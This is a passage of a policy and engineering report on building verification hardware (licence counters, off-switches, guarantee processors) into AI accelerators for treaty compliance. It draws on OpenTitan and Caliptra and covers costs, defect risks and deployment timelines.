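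Caliptra's developers checked its timing at 400 MHz and leave other speeds to the user. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra can be fairly slow because it works mainly during start-up and updates. A security block that controls an accelerator's additions has to keep up with them, and at 2 GHz each clock cycle lasts only 500 picoseconds. The block could store its decision one cycle in advance, which would add just one gate to the accelerator's own path. That gate might add a delay of 10–20 picoseconds. If the path had only 5 picoseconds to spare, the manufacturer would have to redesign it or slow the chip down.

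According to bunniestudios, all memory blocks on a modern chip face the same way, and rules on transistor orientation get stricter at smaller nodes. This constrains placement because the compact signature circuits suited to Petrie's off-switch each need a small memory block. Ten thousand copies would put 10,000 blocks of fixed shape and orientation among the accelerator's logic, and the power network would have to handle the load if many circuits checked licences at once.

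Factory testing can open a way around the protection. To test a chip, the factory links its flip-flops into scan chains, shifts in test values, runs the chip briefly and shifts out the results. Anyone with access to these chains could also read a secret key or write a huge allowance into a licence counter. Caliptra's rules keep the flip-flops that receive its built-in keys out of the chains, and the block can erase its secrets when the chip enters test mode. A licence counter could likewise reset to zero when test mode begins. But the manufacturer also needs test access to diagnose faulty chips that customers return, and an inspector would want proof that nobody can use it to bypass the licence.

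Caliptra requires two secret values, which the company normally wires into the layout just before sending it to the foundry. One disguises the individual secret stored in each chip's fuses. Chips from the same masks share these values, so the company has to keep them confidential. This conflicts with a treaty that lets rivals photograph random chips, since they might read the values from the wiring. The disguising value can come from a physically unclonable function instead. Petrie's main design avoids the problem because it stores only a public key, but a guarantee processor needs a secret key to sign its reports. Anyone who copied that key in the factory could forge the reports, so rival states would also have to supervise key loading.

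A governance block has to prevent its owner from refusing a firmware update that closes a loophole. It therefore needs different rules from OpenTitan, which lets a device's owner take control of the chip and decide when to update it. Google presents this owner control as an advantage. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence specify the oldest firmware version it will work with. With three-month licences, an operator could delay an update for up to three months. The manufacturer would have to support the firmware for as long as the accelerator was in use.

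### The risk to working chips

Some security blocks will have manufacturing defects. If each accelerator had 10,000 blocks, and each block had a one-in-a-million chance of a defect that left it permanently locked, about 1% of accelerators would have at least one locked block. Manufacturers already sell GPUs with some processing units switched off, so they could still sell many of these chips, but not those with a locked block on a connection that every unit needs.

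A university could not show that the defect rate is this low. The smallest 7 nm slot would fit about 1,600 blocks per die, by the earlier estimate, so 100 dies would have 160,000 blocks. Even if every block worked, the true defect rate could be as high as 1 in 53,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 17% of accelerators would have a locked block. A manufacturer would learn the real rate from its first few thousand chips, but by then it would have paid for the masks.

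A design mistake would be more expensive, because nobody can patch fixed logic. At an assumed $30,000 each, a million locked accelerators would be $30 billion of hardware. The manufacturer might therefore want a secret way to switch the blocks off, but a treaty partner would see this as a back door.

### OpenTitan

Google began using other companies' roots of trust in 2009. By 2014 it had decided it needed its own, because suppliers revealed little or nothing about their designs (Google, *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon*, 2025). Google and several partners started OpenTitan in 2018. The non-profit lowRISC hosts the project, and contributors have included ETH Zurich, the chipmaker Nuvoton and the storage companies Seagate and Western Digital.

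| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | Public launch |
| December 2020 | Google and Nuvoton announce work on the first chip |
| June 2023 | Engineers freeze the RTL |
| November 2023 | Tapeout |
| February 2024 | Validated chips |
| February 2025 | Nuvoton starts production |
| March 2026 | Chromebooks with the chip are on sale |

Most of these dates come from OpenTitan's published project history. Google's *OpenTitan at one year* (2020) announced the collaboration with Nuvoton, so a manufacturer was involved almost three years before tapeout. Even with a manufacturer and a buyer in place, getting from tapeout to a product on sale took 28 months.

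OpenTitan's developers tested the design on FPGA boards and in simulation. By 2026 they were running more than 40,000 tests every night, covering over 90% of both the code and the planned functions, according to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026). Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security research institute, worked with the design teams to test manufactured chips, including engineering samples and production chips. Its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that this work led to several hardening measures.

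Google's production announcements don't give the process node or the cost, and All About Circuits' *OpenTitan Partners Release First Open-Source Chip to Commercial Market* noted that the partners had not released all the chip's specifications. The chip's main processor runs at 100 MHz. According to the OpenTitan datasheet for the second generation, moving to newer processes requires design changes, so that generation replaces flash memory and fuses with resistive memory.

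The Chromebook part is a separate chip, so it offers little evidence about fitting a block into an accelerator. A better precedent is Darjeeling, a version of OpenTitan for building into larger chips. In October 2025 Rivos, a start-up that designs data-centre chips for AI, announced that it had loaded the keys into a root of trust based on Darjeeling. The OpenTitan datasheet still lists the circuit that restricts test and debug access across the whole chip as under development. An accelerator company using the open version would have to finish that circuit itself.

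### Caliptra

Caliptra's founders released it as open source on 18 October 2022, according to a presentation at Hot Chips (2023), a chip design conference. Chip companies led the work from the start. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) describes an outside security review of version 0.9, which Microsoft paid for. Version 1.0 followed in February 2024 and version 2.1 in autumn 2025. In August 2026 CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed talks on version 2.2, with contributions from Google, Microsoft and lowRISC.

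The block is small by data-centre standards. *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025), gives its size as 1,640,145 gates, about 0.008% of the earlier estimate for an H100. But it would be large for a university project at 130 nm. The logic alone would take up about 10 mm² at SkyWater's density. Version 2.0 also has a 256 KiB buffer for exchanging data with the rest of the chip, and this buffer would need another 17 mm² at the density of Basilisk's cache. The logic and buffer together would not fit in Cadence's largest slot. Developers can use simulators, emulators and FPGAs instead (CHIPS Alliance, *Caliptra*, 2025).

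Buyers gave chip companies a strong reason to adopt Caliptra. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, an article based partly on conversations with engineers at the launch, reported that Microsoft and Google would probably require it in all the processors, network chips and storage controllers they bought. The two companies aimed to have it in their own chips in 2024. Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon* later reported that Google was adding it to its own designs and working with suppliers of GPUs and other chips. The server-chip company Axiado has integrated it into a control chip. Google, Microsoft and AMD have committed to using Caliptra in cloud or server chips, but these commitments are weaker evidence than a shipped AI accelerator that contains it.

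### When customers do not ask for the feature

Google wants a root of trust to make sure its computers run the software it has approved, but a treaty's verification circuit may have to stop Google from running software it wants to run. Even a customer who accepts the treaty would rather buy an accelerator without the circuit if a competitor could buy one too.

Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% if political leaders strongly backed the scheme. The off-switch needs about 1% of an H100's transistors, so the cost of its silicon could stay within even the strictest limit, but the costs of engineering, delayed product launches and the risk of locked chips might exceed it.

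Adding governance functions to Caliptra would be a shortcut, but its founders designed it to do as little as possible. Bryan Kelly, a Microsoft engineer, warned in SemiAnalysis' article that security technologies get weaker as managers add other functions to them. Major technical decisions also need the votes of three of the four founding companies, so any two could block a licence counter. Caliptra 2.0 adds a separate microcontroller for each chip company's own firmware, and a company could put governance software there without changing the core. The core signs a record of which firmware is running, but that record would not show how much arithmetic the accelerator performs.

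Petrie and colleagues think two other sources of demand could pay for much of the technology. AI companies want to protect their models from theft, and the United States wants to enforce its export controls. Demand for model protection is already influencing products. AMD (2026) lists secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs among the features of its MI400 accelerators. Such links would help a guarantee processor only if the owner did not control the keys. Demand from export controls is less dependable. Petrie and colleagues pointed to a January 2025 US framework with security requirements for some foreign data centres, but the next administration announced that May that it would not enforce the framework.

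Manufacturers will also restrict their own hardware if it makes them money. Ansari mentions Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who buy a licence. Commercial chips can therefore include a licence check. But Intel's licence gives customers extra features, whereas a treaty licence would only let buyers keep using what they had bought.

### Open circuits on a company's tapeout

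Researchers without their own wafers can try to add a circuit to a chip that a company already plans to make. Huang did this with Cramium, the start-up behind the 22 nm security chip mentioned earlier. As he explained on bunniestudios, Cramium wanted advice on open-source strategy and had planned to use only an Arm processor. He agreed to help if it also added an open RISC-V processor.

The tapeout would cost more than $20 million, but the extra processor would take up so little area that it would add almost nothing to the cost. Cramium kept the Arm processor as a fallback because it had no guarantee that the open one would work. Huang also planned an FPGA model of the open parts for outside testers.

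Cramium risked little, because if the open processor had a fault, the company would still have the product it had originally planned. A security block that controls essential operations cannot have such a fallback, because an operator would use it to avoid the licence. An accelerator company might still accept a dormant copy, connected to power and test equipment but unable to stop anything. Researchers could then measure its speed, random numbers and defect rate across thousands of chips made on a leading-edge process. They would not learn whether an active block would slow the accelerator's critical paths, or whether an attacker could disconnect it from the logic it controls.

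### How long development and replacement could take

Petrie and Aarne give three estimates for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, their name for a guarantee processor with a protective enclosure:

| Estimate | What it covers | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10–40 person-years | Designing an open guarantee processor block | A separate project supplies the physical protection |
| $10–100 million | A third-party programme to develop a working system | The processor goes into a network card, and the companies that run data centres help to install it |
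| 3.7–7.9 years | Built-in hardware displacing older accelerators in frontier AI development | A manufacturer is actively working on it, and computing power keeps growing at its recent rate |

The lower end of the first range looks optimistic unless the team can reuse a lot of existing work. Petrie and Aarne suggest starting with a survey of open designs such as OpenTitan. Even if only 15 people had worked full-time on OpenTitan between its public launch and its tapeout, it would have taken 60 person-years. A guarantee processor should ideally also be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 main processing units in Nvidia's Blackwell GPU. If those units made up the whole GPU, each would have about 1.1 billion of its 208 billion transistors, around 165 times as many as Caliptra's logic. However, Petrie and Aarne think a slower processor might be enough.

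The programme also includes a tamper-evident enclosure, a way to record and check workloads, and software to judge whether they follow the rules. The separate estimates add up to roughly 42–92 person-years, or about $10–23 million at an assumed $250,000 per person-year. The most sophisticated checks would take more. A budget near the bottom of the range would therefore leave almost nothing for manufacturing, and Cramium's 22 nm tapeout alone would cost twice as much. The top of the range could pay for such a chip, but not for a new leading-edge accelerator.

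An essay published by IFP, a US think tank, proposes a similar programme for about $30 million over three years. The programme would demonstrate a prototype in realistic conditions and then hand the work to industry. According to the essay, its author also wrote the hardware-enabled guarantee reports, so this is not an independent estimate.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that replacement would take 1–4 years to change all the leading accelerator designs, then another 2.7–3.9 years for the new generation to displace the old one. They call the first range rough because Nvidia does not publish its schedules. The second is based on work by the research group Epoch AI, which found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. At that rate, the older chips would make up about 11% of the total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9. If doubling took 20 months instead, reaching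 those shares would take twice as long, and the whole process would take 6.4–11.8 years.

By the original estimate, a manufacturer that started in December 2026 would make the changeover between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. They think a version added to existing accelerators could be ready in 2–4 years if it proves easy to integrate.

"Displaced" here means only that the old accelerators would be too small a share of the total to compete at the frontier. They could still train any model they can train today, so a treaty with a fixed limit on training would need some other way to monitor them.

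### Ansari's feasibility ratings

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 governance mechanisms on a four-point scale. These ratings are the most relevant to verification hardware:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Checking a chip's location by software | Near-term |
| Remote checks that build on existing commercial security features | Near-term |
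| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor | Requires R&D |
| Built-in off-switch | Requires R&D |
| Approval of training runs by several parties' keys | Speculative |

"Requires R&D" means a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype. "Near-term" means the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. Ansari took the ratings from published work and chose the more cautious one when sources disagreed.

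Newer prototypes may justify a higher rating for some functions. El-Hadedy's WADJET gate lets an authority set how much arithmetic each job on an FPGA accelerator may do, and Petrie and Aarne mention an earlier guarantee-processor prototype that measures power use. Neither counts operations inside a data-centre GPU whose owner is trying to falsify the count, so Ansari's rating still seems right for a treaty.

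Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms and another 4 years to deploy them widely. The total of 5.5–8 years largely overlaps with Petrie and Aarne's range, but the two estimates are not fully independent because Onni Aarne worked on both. Ansari adds that chip manufacturing may remain concentrated in a few companies for about that long. If manufacturing spreads to more countries, a treaty would need the cooperation of more manufacturers.

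### Whether academics or manufacturers should go first

IFP's essay argues that companies are unlikely to build verification hardware by themselves, because none has all the necessary skills, resources and incentives. On this view, someone else has to show that it works before industry will invest. But the essay warns that scattered academic grants would produce slow progress with little relevance to leading hardware. It argues instead for a coordinated programme, with either several competing teams or one organisation set up for the purpose.

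The other position is that only manufacturers can answer the most important questions. Petrie and Aarne themselves are most uncertain about how easily the hardware would fit into modern accelerators at short notice. More FPGA prototypes would do little to reduce that uncertainty, because it depends on confidential layouts, maintenance practices and the exact timing of an accelerator's instructions.

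An academic prototype is not always necessary, since chip companies started Caliptra themselves. But they already had years of experience with roots of trust, and customers who wanted one. Nobody has comparable experience with an off-switch that a hostile state must not be able to bypass. The flaw in Petrie's antifuse design would let an attacker guess a licence in weeks. Academics can find this kind of mistake for very little money, and a manufacturer might otherwise build it into a million chips.

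Work on the logic should therefore start in academia, but a manufacturer can help before a prototype is finished. An engineer at an accelerator company could tell researchers which operations have timing to spare, or how often technicians need to open a server. Such advice would cost far less than a tapeout and could keep a university from spending two years on a block that no accelerator has room for.
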